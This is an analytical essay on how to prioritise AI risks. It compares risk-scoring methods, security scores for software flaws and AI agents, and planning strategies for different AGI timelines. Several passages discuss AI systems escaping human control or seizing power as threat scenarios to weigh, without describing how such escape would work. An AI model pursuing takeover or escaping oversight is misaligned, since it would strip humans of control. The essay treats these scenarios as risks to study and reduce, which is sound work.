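80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* warns that a motivated person could make a problem look more or less pressing by defining it differently. If an analyst splits a problem and the spending on it into equal halves, each half has half the importance and twice the neglectedness, so the product stays the same. An analyst who narrows the problem for only one factor gets a meaningless result. If nobody spends anything on a problem yet, its neglectedness is infinite.

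Because the factors vary so much, 80,000 Hours scores them on a logarithmic scale, on which two more points mean ten times as much. For example, spending is about $300 billion a year on global health and under $100 million on factory farming, so factory farming is more than 1,000 times as neglected. The analyst should add scores on such a scale, as with the tenfold matrix bands. Loss of control scores 6.6 points higher than biased hiring software on expected harm and 3.6 points lower on r. Its net lead of about 3 points means that the same budget does roughly 35 times as much good when spent on loss of control.

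Adding scores fails if a point means different things for different factors. In the 80,000 Hours framework, scale varies by eight orders of magnitude and solvability, or tractability, by four. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a forum post, argues that tractability varies by only two or three, because doubling the resources tends to solve a similar share of most problems. Suppose a funder rates both factors from 1 to 5, with the ratings covering eight orders of magnitude for scale and two for tractability. Each point is then a factor of 100 for scale but only about 3 for tractability. A problem one point ahead on scale and two points behind on tractability is ten times as good a use of money, but its total is one point lower.

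Even consistent logarithmic scores can mislead when a factor is very uncertain. If the scale of a problem is equally likely to be 1 or 100, the average scale is 50.5, but the average of the two scores corresponds to a scale of only 10. A funder who scores the typical case will undervalue problems with a small chance of being enormous.

### The running example with tractability ratings

Suppose the analyst from the matrix example wants to reward tractable risks and adds a third rating from 1 to 5, based on the share of the risk removed, with cutoffs at 1, 3, 10 and 30%. The five scenarios get ratings of 4, 3, 3, 1 and 5. The table shows the product and the sum of the three ratings, and a score that leaves out severity.

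| Scenario | Likelihood, severity, tractability | Product | Sum | P × r | Expected marginal benefit ($ billion) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A. Mass AI fraud | 5, 2, 4 | 40 | 11 | 0.09 | 4.5 |
| B. Grid cyberattack | 3, 3, 3 | 27 | 9 | 0.01 | 5 |
| C. AI-assisted pandemic | 1, 5, 3 | 15 | 9 | 0.001 | 20 |
| D. Loss of control of advanced AI | 1, 5, 1 | 5 | 7 | 0.00005 | 50 |
| E. Biased hiring software | 5, 1, 5 | 25 | 11 | 0.285 | 1.4 |

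Loss of control tied with the pandemic and the hiring software on the matrix. Including the tractability rating puts it last, whether the ratings are multiplied or summed, even though the budget would do the most good there.

This happens because ratings from 1 to 5 lose the scale of the differences between scenarios. Biased hiring software is 95 times as likely as loss of control and 60 times as tractable, while loss of control is 200,000 times as severe. The ratings turn each of these ratios into 5. Biased hiring software then rates higher on two factors and lower on one, so its product is five times as large. With three such ratings, a scenario that is extreme on a single factor will nearly always rank below one that does well on the other two.

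A score can include tractability without distorting the ranking much. The analyst can go back to the tenfold matrix bands and add a tractability band of 1 for 0.1 to 1% of the risk removed, 2 for 1 to 10%, and 3 for anything higher. The totals are then 10 for loss of control, 9 for the pandemic, 8 for both the grid attack and fraud, and 7 for biased hiring software. This matches the order by expected marginal benefit, except for the tie between the grid attack and fraud, whose benefits are $5 billion and $4.5 billion.

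If the scores are not logarithms, multiplying them gives a total of zero to a risk that nobody can reduce, which is right for a spending decision. Adding them still gives that risk points for being likely and severe, so it could receive money that would achieve nothing.

Leaving out severity distorts the ranking more than rounding it does. P × r ranks the scenarios E, A, B, C, D, the exact reverse of their order by benefit, even though every input is accurate and on a ratio scale. A team that asks only which problems are likely and fixable makes this mistake, and will fill its work plan with small, common harms.

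A planner should fund loss of control last if the budget would remove only 0.01% of that risk instead of 0.5%. The benefit would then fall from $50 billion to $1 billion, below the $1.4 billion for biased hiring software. Loss of control would still have the largest expected harm on the list, at $10,000 billion, so its low rank would reflect only how little this budget can do about it. A different action, such as research into better countermeasures, would have its own r and might deserve money.

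### Double counting and correlated factors

A score with ratio scales and all the right factors can still be wrong if it counts the same fact twice. Suppose the 2% probability of an AI-assisted pandemic already assumes that AI companies will install filters for dangerous biology questions. If the analyst then counts those filters as the 5% of the risk that the budget would remove, the analyst credits the budget with a reduction that the probability already includes.

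Detection ratings can lead to the same error. If inspectors miss one faulty part in ten, and the analyst has counted only the faults that reached customers, multiplying by a tenth again makes the risk look ten times too small. The error can also raise a score, as when multiplying r by neglectedness counts a problem's lack of funding twice.

Correlation between factors is harder to spot. Multiplying an average probability by an average tractability gives the right answer only if the two are uncorrelated. They may be correlated for loss of control, because if advanced AI is hard to control, a catastrophe is more likely and the same money probably achieves less.

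Suppose control is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, the probability of loss of control is 1.9% and the budget removes 0.1% of the risk. If it is easy, the probability is 0.1% and the budget removes 0.9%. The averages are 1% and 0.5%, as in the running example. But the benefit is $19 billion in the hard case and $9 billion in the easy one, which averages $14 billion instead of $50 billion. Loss of control therefore ranks below the pandemic, where the benefit is $20 billion.

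The correlation could also be positive. If the budget removed 0.9% of the risk in the dangerous case and 0.1% in the safe one, the average benefit would be $86 billion. The analyst can avoid the error by multiplying within each case before averaging. A planner who compares short and long timelines for AI has to do the same.

### Software flaws, where outcomes allow a check

Security teams can test a ranking of software flaws against what happened later, which nobody can do with a ranking of AI catastrophes. These teams have far more flaws than they can fix, and attackers exploit only a few. Two widely used public scores measure severity and probability separately. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's technical severity from 0 to 10. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit it within 30 days.

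The choice changes which flaws get fixed first. *Assessing Vulnerability Risks*, guidance from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, describes one flaw with a CVSS score of 9.8 and a 0.08% chance of exploitation, and another with a score of 7.4 and a 1% chance. A team that goes by CVSS starts with the first flaw, although attackers are about 12 times as likely to exploit the second.

Security researchers judge such rankings by three shares. Effort is the share of all flaws that a team would fix. Coverage is the share of all exploited flaws that it would fix, and efficiency is the share of its fixes that would go to exploited flaws. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, from the company that develops EPSS, compares two strategies with similar coverage:

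| Strategy | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fix every flaw with CVSS 7 or higher | 50.7% | 74.6% | about 6% |
| Fix the flaws with the highest EPSS scores | 6% | about the same | 47% |

By this count, the probability score achieves the same coverage with about an eighth of the work. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that the score's newer model, from June 2026, reached 0.633, compared with 0.514 for its predecessor, on a measure where random guessing scores about 0.025 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

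These are the developer's own figures, and an independent test gave a less one-sided result. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) reconstructed both scores as they stood 30 days after each flaw was published. They used each method to choose 5% of the flaws and counted how many of those were added to the US government's list of known exploited flaws in the next 180 days. For flaws published between March and December 2025, EPSS caught 16 of 40 and CVSS caught 5. Random choice would have caught about 2. For the first quarter of 2026, CVSS caught 4 of 11 and EPSS caught 3, a difference too small to mean much. In each period, more than half of the exploited flaws were caught by neither method.

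Much of the CVSS result was due to range compression. In the 2025 group, 3,743 flaws tied at 9.8, so the tie-breaking rule, which favored older flaws, decided 1,678 of the 1,919 places. The best possible choice among the tied flaws would have raised the CVSS count to 9, still well short of 16. For early 2026, a different tie-breaking rule could have given CVSS a count anywhere from 1 to 5.

Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, are more critical of EPSS. They compared four scoring systems on 600 Microsoft flaws and found that the systems agreed very little. They also checked flaws on the government's list and found that fewer than 20% had ever scored above 50% on EPSS before they were listed, while CVSS tended to rate such flaws as severe. This is a problem for anyone who waits for a high probability before acting, but it is weaker evidence against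 using EPSS to rank flaws. Only about one flaw in a thousand in Martinuz and Ceravolo's 2025 group joined the list, so a flaw with a 10% chance of exploitation already deserves attention.

All these tests count exploited flaws without measuring the damage that followed, so a flaw that let attackers shut down a hospital counts the same as one that exposed a single abandoned website. The results support adding probability to a severity score but give no reason to drop severity. Dropping it would be much worse for AI scenarios, because ranking the running example by probability alone reverses the correct order.

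Many security teams therefore use both numbers, as *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge (2026)* notes. Multiplying them is unsound because a CVSS score of 10 does not mean twice the harm of a 5. A company can calculate expected harm by multiplying the probability of exploitation by its own estimate of what an attack on the affected machines would cost.

### Scores for AI agents

Security organizations are now building similar scores for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a database. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, released version 0.8 of its AI scoring system, AIVSS, in March 2026. It starts from the CVSS score of a flaw and adds an "uplift" for what the agent can do:

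**Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of ten factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier**

**AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor**

The ten factors include autonomy, tool access and self-modification, and each counts as 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an attack and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. The mitigation factor runs from 1 down to 0.67.

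If an attack has been demonstrated, a flaw with a CVSS score of 8 in an agent whose factors sum to 6 gets an uplift of 2 × 0.6 × 0.97, or about 1.2. This brings its score to 9.2, which counts as critical. The score is 8.6, or high, if the attack is only theoretical, and 6.1, or medium, if the attack has been demonstrated but the strongest mitigation is in place.

The uplift is sensible because, as OWASP points out, a database flaw does more harm in an agent that can read the data and email it to a competitor than in a passive reporting tool. But the formula shrinks the differences between flaws' scores in the most capable agents. If all ten factors are at their maximum, any flaw that attackers already exploit scores 10, whether its CVSS score was 2 or 9.

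The mitigation factor has the same effect as the detection rating in an RPN. Under the strongest mitigation, a flaw with the highest possible score falls to 6.7, which is medium. A manager who looks only at high and critical flaws would miss it, though it could be the worst flaw on the system if the mitigation failed. The threat multiplier also lowers the scores of attacks that nobody has tried yet, which include most catastrophic AI scenarios.

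OWASP warns that its scores are ordinal. It tells users not to average them and to treat scores within one severity band as equal. That is good advice, but the formula has already added and multiplied ratings to produce each score. OWASP is also working on a decision tree based on Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, a method for software flaws. In the US government's version, an analyst answers questions such as whether attackers already use the flaw and whether it threatens public well-being, and the answers lead to a recommended action. Like the car industry's tables, this approach avoids arithmetic on ratings, and nobody would mistake its recommendation for a measurement of risk.

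### The case for simple scores

There is evidence for simple scores. *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis*, a blog post based on the work of the risk consultant Douglas Hubbard, cites research by the psychologist Robyn Dawes on clinical judgements. Dawes found that adding up a few weighted factors predicted outcomes better than experts' intuition did, even when the weights came from intuition. People are good at picking out the factors that matter but poor at combining several that point in different directions, whereas even a crude formula combines them the same way every time.

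This is a fair argument against replacing a scoring sheet with a discussion and a show of hands, especially where people have checked the scores against results. Hubbard accepts scoring methods that use observations and real measures, provided their users validate them afterwards. EPSS meets this standard because its developers fit the weights to recorded attacks. Empirical Security's *EPSS* contrasts this with the common practice of picking factors that feel important and assigning them weights. A factory with years of defect records could test its RPNs the same way.

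Most AI risk scores have no such record. Hubbard warns that even useless methods have a strong placebo effect, so users' satisfaction with a score is weak evidence that it works. Hubbard also found that about 75% of responses on five-point scales are a 3 or a 4, which makes it hard to distinguish one risk from another.

For common AI harms, the missing evidence may come with time. Companies that log attacks on their agents could compare OWASP's scores with the damage that followed and adjust the weights of the ten factors, which now all count equally. Loss of control has no series of past cases to learn from. A team that scores it can still use the easy part of Dawes's method by choosing the factors in advance and combining them by a fixed rule. The team should combine rough estimates of probability, harm and tractability rather than ratings from 1 to 5, because the 1-to-5 scale would determine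 the ranking before anyone had looked at the risk.

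## Planning for the futures where effort matters most

In the running example, the 0.5% tractability of loss of control is an average over many possible futures. In some, advanced AI is easy to control and ordinary precautions are enough, while in others control is so hard that no affordable precaution helps. A planner's money changes the outcome only in the futures in between, so planning for those alone may seem sensible.

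Conditioning on impact means planning as if the world were one in which one's effort matters. Weighting by impact instead considers every future, and the planner multiplies the estimated probability of each by the estimated leverage available in it, much as in the formula for expected marginal benefit. The two methods often recommend the same work. They differ most when the futures where effort matters are improbable, because conditioning ignores how improbable they are.

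### Why effort pays most near even odds

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky explained the appeal of the middle cases in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a 2017 dialogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit he co-founded. A security expert in the dialogue puts the odds against a badly led drone project at 1,000,000 to 1. Good advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, but that only raises the probability of success from 0.0001% to 0.0005%. For a project with a 15% chance of success, the same fivefold improvement in odds would raise the chance to 47%.

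The probability of success is a logistic function of its log-odds, so the curve is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. If d is the probability of doom, meaning human extinction or something about as bad, a small, fixed push on the log-odds changes d in proportion to d × (1 − d). This factor is 0.25 when d is 50%, 0.09 when d is 10% or 90%, and about 0.01 when d is 1% or 99%. The same push therefore changes the probability of doom about 25 times as much when d is 50% as when it is 1% or 99%.

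The formula assumes that a year of work gives the same push in every future, but nobody has measured whether it does. A planner may know which companies to advise in one future and have no contacts in another. Still, the formula gives planners a good reason to look for futures where the odds are near even, though people disagree about what to do with the rest.

### Yudkowsky's objections to conditioning

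In April 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was almost certain to fail at making advanced AI safe. Many people respond to such forecasts by saying they should act as if their own plan will work, because if it can't, everyone dies anyway. Yudkowsky rejected this reasoning for several reasons, the easiest to check being that assumptions like this one accumulate.

Suppose a planner assumes that AI companies will agree to slow down, then that a cheap technique will keep their systems under control, and then that governments will make everyone use it. If each assumption has a 20% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. The plan may be excellent in those cases, but it is useless otherwise. Yudkowsky complained that people who reason this way rarely count how often they have done it. In the 2017 dialogue, an investor says she may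 as well assume that the bad news is false. The security expert answers that someone might do this once in a lifetime, but "doing it more than once is sheer madness."

The example treats the three assumptions as independent, which makes their joint probability lower than in some real cases. If companies that agree to slow down are also more likely to adopt a control technique, and governments more likely to enforce it, the later assumptions might each have a 50% chance once the first one holds. The chance that all three hold would then be 5%, about six times the 0.8% in the independent case, but a planner who doesn't multiply the probabilities can't tell the two cases apart.

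Yudkowsky also argued that in the worlds that survive, people faced how bad their situation was, built up skills and resources, and were ready when something unexpectedly went well, rather than betting on a particular lucky break. Nobody can observe a sample of surviving worlds, so this is a judgement about how difficult projects succeed. It is plausible when people can't predict which lucky break will come, but less so when they can identify the one thing a plan needs.

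Another objection is that people overestimate their plans' chances. Yudkowsky held that in a new and untested field, a plan that seems to have a 40% chance has practically none, and that desperate schemes also use up money and people that better projects need. If every plan deserved the same discount, their order would not change, so overoptimism counts against conditioning only if people overrate bets on improbable assumptions more than they overrate other plans. That may well be true, since people who have decided to ignore bad news have also stopped looking for flaws.

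Conditioning on the three assumptions is harmless when comparing two plans that both depend on them, because accounting for the assumptions' probability would reduce the value of both plans by the same 99.2%. The error appears when the planner compares either plan with one that doesn't depend on the assumptions. Suppose a plan would cut the risk of extinction by 50 percentage points, but only if all three assumptions held. Its expected reduction is 0.8% of 50, or 0.4 points. A project that cuts the risk by one point in the world as it is would be two and a half times as good.

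Yudkowsky suggested that people who find such small numbers discouraging should count improvements in the log-odds of survival, which he called "dignity," with one point for each doubling of the odds. Within a single future, this ranks plans in the same order as the probability of survival. It doesn't work for comparing different futures, because moving from 0.001% to 0.002% earns as much dignity as moving from 25% to 40%. A planner dividing a budget among futures needs to compare gains in percentage points instead.

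### Playing to one's outs

Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI safety, found Yudkowsky's goal of "dying with dignity" depressing and proposed another. In card games such as Magic: The Gathering, an "out" is a card that could still win a losing game. A good player who is far behind stops trying to limit the damage and plays as if that card will come. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (Ladish, 2022) recommends the same attitude to AI risk. Ladish considered the strategy the same as Yudkowsky's and thought only the mindset differed.

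Ladish distinguished "comfortable improbabilities" from things that must go right for humanity to survive, to keep this kind of planning from becoming another way of assuming good luck. If every successful plan has several necessary parts, it can be reasonable to work on one of them even if the others will probably fail. A person who knows of no outs should look for some rather than settle for the nearest substitute.

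The distinction is sound as long as the planner still accounts for the chance that the other parts fail. Suppose survival requires three things, each with a 20% chance, and a research team can raise one of them to 30%. The chance of survival rises from 0.8% to 1.2%, a gain of 0.4 percentage points. If the team assumes that the other two parts will succeed, it will estimate a gain of 10 points, which is 25 times too high. Working on the necessary part may still be the team's best option, but the team has to use the 0.4-point gain when comparing it with the alternatives.

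Commenters on Ladish's post objected that a card player knows which cards are left in the deck, while nobody knows all the ways AI could turn out well. Something that looks like an out may not be one, and the outs people have thought of may be a small share of the total. Suppose the only known route to survival has a 2% chance and routes nobody has thought of add up to 6%. A drastic campaign raises the known route to 3% but makes governments distrust safety researchers, which cuts the unknown routes to 4%. The overall chance falls from 8% to 7%, but the campaigners see only the gain in the known route.

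One commenter concluded that a player in this position should just make moves that are good in general. Another worried that a hundred people who each play to their own outs would get in one another's way. Ladish replied that finding outs is hard whatever it is called, and that having too few people trying to make good plans was a bigger problem than dangerous plans. The commenters and Ladish could both be right, since the commenters were discussing how to choose among plans, while Ladish was concerned with how few there are to choose from.

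### Estimating plausibility and tractability separately

A May 2023 forum post made the case for weighting by impact. Like conditioning, this approach is based on the insight that effort is worth more in some futures, but it keeps the estimates of plausibility and tractability separate until the last step.

Its main example is the public's appetite for AI regulation, on an arbitrary scale from 0 to 10. Low values are more plausible, and plausibility falls in a straight line to zero at 10. Tractability is highest at 5, because regulation would be too weak to help if the appetite were very low and would pass without anyone's help if it were very high. The post models tractability as the slope of a logistic curve with a scale of 1.5. In symbols, with x for the appetite, the weight on each value is:

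**Weight ∝ (10 − x) × slope of the logistic curve at x**

Calculating the shares from these stated parameters gives the following table:

| Appetite for regulation | Probability | Share by tractability alone | Share by probability × tractability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Below 4 | 64% | 33% | 49% |
| 4 to 6 | 20% | 35% | 35% |
| Above 6 | 16% | 33% | 17% |

According to the post, two thirds of the available impact lies between 4 and 6, with the peak at about 4.6, but its parameters put about 35% in that range, with the peak near 4.2. Changing the scale can't reproduce both of the post's figures, because a curve narrow enough to put two thirds of the impact between 4 and 6 would peak at about 4.85.

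The correction strengthens the post's argument. A planner who conditioned on impact would prepare for a moderate appetite for regulation, where effort is most effective. Yet almost half of the weighted impact lies at appetite levels below 4, where each hour of work achieves less but the futures are much more likely. Although the low and high ends are equally tractable, the low end deserves about three times as much attention once probability is included.

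Separate estimates are also easier to revise. Suppose a team has put all its effort into preparing for a future with a 5% probability because nothing seemed to help in another future with a 10% probability. If someone then discovers an equally effective measure for the second future, the team should switch, since the same work is worth twice as much there. A team that has stopped considering the second future may never hear of the discovery.

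Weighting also lets a planner compare the goal with other things of value. If a card player values a win at $100 and going home early at $1, resigning makes sense once the chance of winning drops below 1%. A player who thinks only about the hands that win will never resign. A foundation choosing between AI risk and malaria likewise needs to know the chance that its AI grants will matter at all.

### Early and late AI

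People in AI safety have argued about impact weighting most when discussing timelines, their forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability. That level is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can.

*When you plan according to your AI timelines*, a forum post, discusses whether to plan around the median future or the median future in which humanity survives. Its author gave AGI a 70% chance of arriving within 20 years, but expected that in most futures where humanity survives, people would have gained extra time by agreeing to hold off or by using a limited AI. Planning around survival therefore meant planning for AGI in about 30 years. The author still used the ordinary median for personal decisions, such as what to do before dying.

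A commenter objected to this one-sided choice. If a planner can condition on success, another could condition on failure, because those are the worlds that needed more help. Conditioning on success also gives extra weight to futures that were safe anyway. The commenter proposed weighting the arrival of AGI in year t by its probability times the leverage factor from the logistic curve:

**Weight = P(t) × d × (1 − d)**

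Suppose early AGI has a 30% probability and d is then 50%, while late AGI has a 70% probability and d is only 10%. The weights are 0.3 × 0.25, or 0.075, for early AGI and 0.7 × 0.09, or 0.063, for late AGI. Dividing each by their sum gives the last row of this table:

| Planning rule | Early AGI | Late AGI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Probability alone | 30% | 70% |
| Condition on survival | 19% | 81% |
| Condition on doom | 68% | 32% |
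| Probability × leverage | 54% | 46% |

All four rows use the same beliefs. Early AGI seems like a minor concern when we condition on survival and the main one when we condition on doom. The leverage weights fall in between because they measure how much effort can change each outcome, not how the outcome will turn out.

The 54% in the last row is a share of planning effort. The probability of early AGI is still 30%, and anyone who asks for a forecast should hear that number. The probability of doom in this example is 0.3 × 50% plus 0.7 × 10%, or 22%, but a planner who mistook 54% and 46% for probabilities would get 32%. A colleague who took the 54% for a forecast and applied the leverage factor again would give early AGI 77% of the effort.

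The formula also leaves out factors that other commenters mentioned, such as how clearly people can see a future, whether anyone else will be paying attention, and how much influence the planner will have. If a year of work shifted the log-odds twice as far in the early future as in the late one, early AGI would get 70% of the weight. One commenter noted that which futures could go either way depends on the strategy and on what everyone else does, so a planner can't prepare for a single "marginal" future. Another warned that people may fudge such calculations to make themselves comfortable, a problem that also affects the probabilities they state.

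### The case for acting on short timelines

The argument for prioritizing scenarios in which AI arrives early predates current forecasts. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) advised working early and on risks that might come early, other things being equal, because nobody knows when each risk will arrive, extra work brings diminishing returns, and more people will probably join in later. Scenarios in which AI comes soon were fairly unlikely, but the world might still have been neglecting them, since nobody would have time to address them later.

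Five years later, in *What considerations influence whether I have more influence*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo listed reasons for having more influence over one timeline than another. If AI arrives soon, people know more about what it will be like and which companies will build it, and some safety researchers already work at those companies. Some of the other considerations seemed to him to roughly cancel out.

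By 2026, the early arrival of advanced AI no longer looked so unlikely. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published that April, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research put the chance that AI will be able to do all AI research and development by the end of 2028 at slightly under 30%, up from about 15%. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Greenblatt expected this around 2030 or 2031, and AI that beats all humans on the job around 2033.

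Greenblatt argues that most people working on AI risk should focus on short timelines, for three distinct reasons. The first is how probable short timelines are. The second is leverage, which Greenblatt considers higher if AI arrives early because fewer people will have joined the field, plans can fit today's companies and methods, and the danger is greater. The third is that work for an early arrival usually stays useful if AI comes later, while work for a late arrival is less often useful if AI comes early.

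On the logistic curve, riskier worlds offer more leverage only up to a point. The leverage factor almost triples as d rises from 10% to 50%, then falls back to its starting value as d reaches 90%. Greenblatt told 80,000 Hours that the safety community had concentrated too much on optimistic worlds, although much of the risk lies in the pessimistic ones. This is a good correction for anyone who conditions on success, but a very risky future can still offer little chance to reduce the risk.

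The short-timelines view favors work on techniques that current companies could adopt to address the risk of AI systems escaping human control or seizing power within a few years. It gives less priority to dangers that develop over decades. The main exception Greenblatt names is the argument that improving the long-run future may have more leverage if AI comes later. He does not currently agree with this argument but is very uncertain.

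### Takeover and trajectory

MacAskill and Taylor examine that exception in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). (Forethought is a research organization that studies how to prepare for advanced AI.) They divide the ways of improving the long-term future in two. Takeover impact comes from making it less likely that AI seizes control. Trajectory impact comes from making the future better if AI doesn't, for instance by preventing a coup that uses AI. Each is a product:

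- **Takeover impact** = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover
- **Trajectory impact** = increase in the value of that future × probability of avoiding a takeover

People who argue for short timelines usually estimate only how far they can reduce takeover risk. MacAskill and Taylor point out that this reduction is worth more if the future it protects is better. They each estimated the chance of a "near-best" future, assuming no takeover, if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. To get each estimate, they multiplied the probabilities of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, giving power to people with good enough values, and avoiding later failures to reflect or bargain well.

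| Full automation of AI research | Taylor's estimate | MacAskill's estimate |
|---|---:|---:|
| By 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| By 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| By 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Taylor's and MacAskill's estimates of the future's value differ by a factor of three to five, mostly because MacAskill sets a much higher bar for good enough values. But both rate 2035 highest. They estimate that the future is 29% (Taylor) or 54% (MacAskill) more valuable if automation comes by 2035 than if it comes by 2027. Very early AI leaves more room for a small group to seize power, and very late AI makes it more likely that China leads, which they expect to lower the value of the future. Taylor's figure for 2045 contains an error. The four probabilities behind it (75, 95, 55 and 40%) multiply to 0.16, so the value for 2035 is about 75% higher than for 2045, not 93% as printed.

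Someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore need to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once probably meet this condition. Funders may not, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, and they might later be able to fund research done by AI systems. For trajectory work, MacAskill and Taylor tentatively favor long timelines, because a takeover is less likely then and there will be more time to learn what helps.

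These comparisons measure only leverage, so they must still be weighted by each scenario's probability. A researcher might be able to cut takeover risk by two points in the 2027 scenario and one point in the 2035 scenario. By Taylor's values, the early work has more leverage, at 2 × 0.21 = 0.42 against 1 × 0.27 = 0.27. But if the researcher thinks the 2035 scenario is twice as likely, the later work scores higher, at 2 × 0.27 = 0.54 against 0.42.

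Forethought calls the note rough, and MacAskill and Taylor admit that they could have ranked short timelines first if they had made the estimates on another day. Their results also depend heavily on their assumption about China. One reader objected that they barely explain why they expect the United States to lose its lead, although they do mention that China could build its own chip industry and expand production faster. The formulas are more robust than the estimates, because a planner who disagrees with every number still has to consider both terms.

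The value of a rescued future can also depend on the threat. Trammell (2018), in *Which World Gets Saved*, asks what we would learn about humanity if a world war had been about to destroy it. Suppose people are equally likely to be peaceful or violent by nature, and a peaceful future is worth 100 and a violent one 20. An asteroid is equally likely to strike either kind of world, so stopping one saves a future worth 60 on average. If war would destroy 10% of violent worlds but only 1% of peaceful ones, preventing it saves a future worth about 27 on average, because the world saved is probably a violent one.

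Commenters replied that behavior depends heavily on circumstances, so one near-disaster is weak evidence about human nature, and that many wars could start by accident. Both points shrink the gap. For AI, the effect could come from competence, since a civilization that needed a last-minute rescue from its own AI might handle the next problem badly too. Nobody has good evidence on the size of this effect.

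### A distribution adjusted for leverage

Trevor Levin, who works on AI policy, builds leverage into the timeline itself. Levin argues that planners should ask when people will make the most important decisions about AI, which may be well before or after any technical milestone. Greenblatt, asked about this, put 15% of the importance before 2029 and 40% after 2036, noticeably later than Greenblatt's own forecast for the technology. Levin multiplies these shares by a leverage factor and rescales them to add up to 100%:

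| Period | Share of decision importance | Leverage factor | Adjusted share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033 to 2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Levin applies this to a two-year master's degree starting in January 2027, which would make a policy worker 40% more effective until 2036. By importance alone, the degree is slightly better, scoring 63 against 60 without it. The worker gives up the 15% before 2029 but gets 1.4 times the 45% from 2029 to 2036. With the adjusted shares, the degree scores 60 against 87 without it.

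Most of this result comes from the leverage factors, which are weakly supported. Levin adapted them from the median answers to a somewhat different question in a 2024 internal survey, and says they could be "totally wrong." If the early factor were 1.5 instead of 3 and the late factor two thirds instead of one third, the four periods would get 24, 27, 21 and 28%, and the case for hurrying would mostly disappear. Applying the factors also risks double counting, because anyone who judges a decision important partly because people could still influence it has already included some leverage.

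Under Levin's own factors, threats from the next generation or two of AI systems get the most work, and people who can already help should start immediately. Threats that require new specialists get less, because training those specialists takes up the most heavily weighted years. The 44% is even further from a probability than the 54% in the earlier example, because it combines importance with leverage and doesn't estimate when AGI will arrive.

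### Broad timelines and a division of labor

Toby Ord agrees that planners should hedge against early AI but doubts that specialists should hedge much more than they already do. His threshold is AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. His median date for reaching it is 2038, but his 80% range runs from three to a hundred years away. Because experts have disagreed for years, he thinks everyone should hold a similarly broad distribution and prepare for all of it.

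The possibility that transformative AI arrives early reduces the value of slow projects less than people expect. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and Ord gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving before then, so the book would keep about 80% of its expected value. Early work on AI safety is still worth more because it is neglected, so some slow projects will lose out to it. Ord guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to have an effect should stick with it about half the time.

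A broad distribution over AI timelines means planning for other threats too. By 2035, different companies or countries may lead in AI, unemployment may be high, and the public may want much stricter laws. Ord therefore wants more people to found research fields and organizations, which produce results late but can grow for years. Greenblatt accepts most of this but still favors focusing on short timelines. The two disagree less about the dates than about how much difference effort makes in each scenario and how useful early work remains if AI arrives later.

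Applied to the same list of threats, these approaches would divide the work differently:

| Approach | Futures that get most weight | Threats that gain most |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on survival | Late AGI, after a delay | Those that a long pause would give people time to solve |
| Greenblatt | The next few years | Takeover by systems from today's leading companies |
| MacAskill and Taylor | 2027 to 2035 for takeover, about 2045 for trajectory | Takeover first, then coups and concentrated power |
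| Levin | Before 2029 | Those that current policy staff can address now |
| Ord | A wide spread of dates | Also those that need new fields or institutions |

People in the same community can plan for different scenarios. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, suggests that people in AI companies and key government jobs should focus on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all give the same probabilities. These groups differ in leverage, which shouldn't affect their forecasts.

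The total also depends on how everyone else responds. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* compares the world's safety effort to a thermostat, because people do more when they see warning signs and less when the signs go away. A project that removes a visible problem may lead others to cut their own efforts, so its leverage is smaller than it looks. If the problem comes back in a form nobody can see, the project could do harm. A planner can include these responses in the leverage estimate for each future, but only if that estimate is still separate from the probability.

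## How stakes and purpose change the probabilities people state

A planner can keep probability, severity and leverage in separate columns and still blend them, because the people who supply the probabilities may already have adjusted them. People may overstate the probability of an outcome they dread and understate the probability of harm from a technology they like. Experiments have found effects of both kinds, even when participants were not paid or graded and had not persuaded themselves of a comfortable assumption.

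### Poisoned apples and falling debris

Real events are a poor test of whether severity changes people's probability estimates, because severe events are usually rarer than mild ones and people tend to overestimate rare events regardless of severity. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the probability of negative events*, avoided this problem by using invented events whose probability participants could see. Harris's doctoral thesis, *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability* (2009), covers the same experiments and two others that found no effect.

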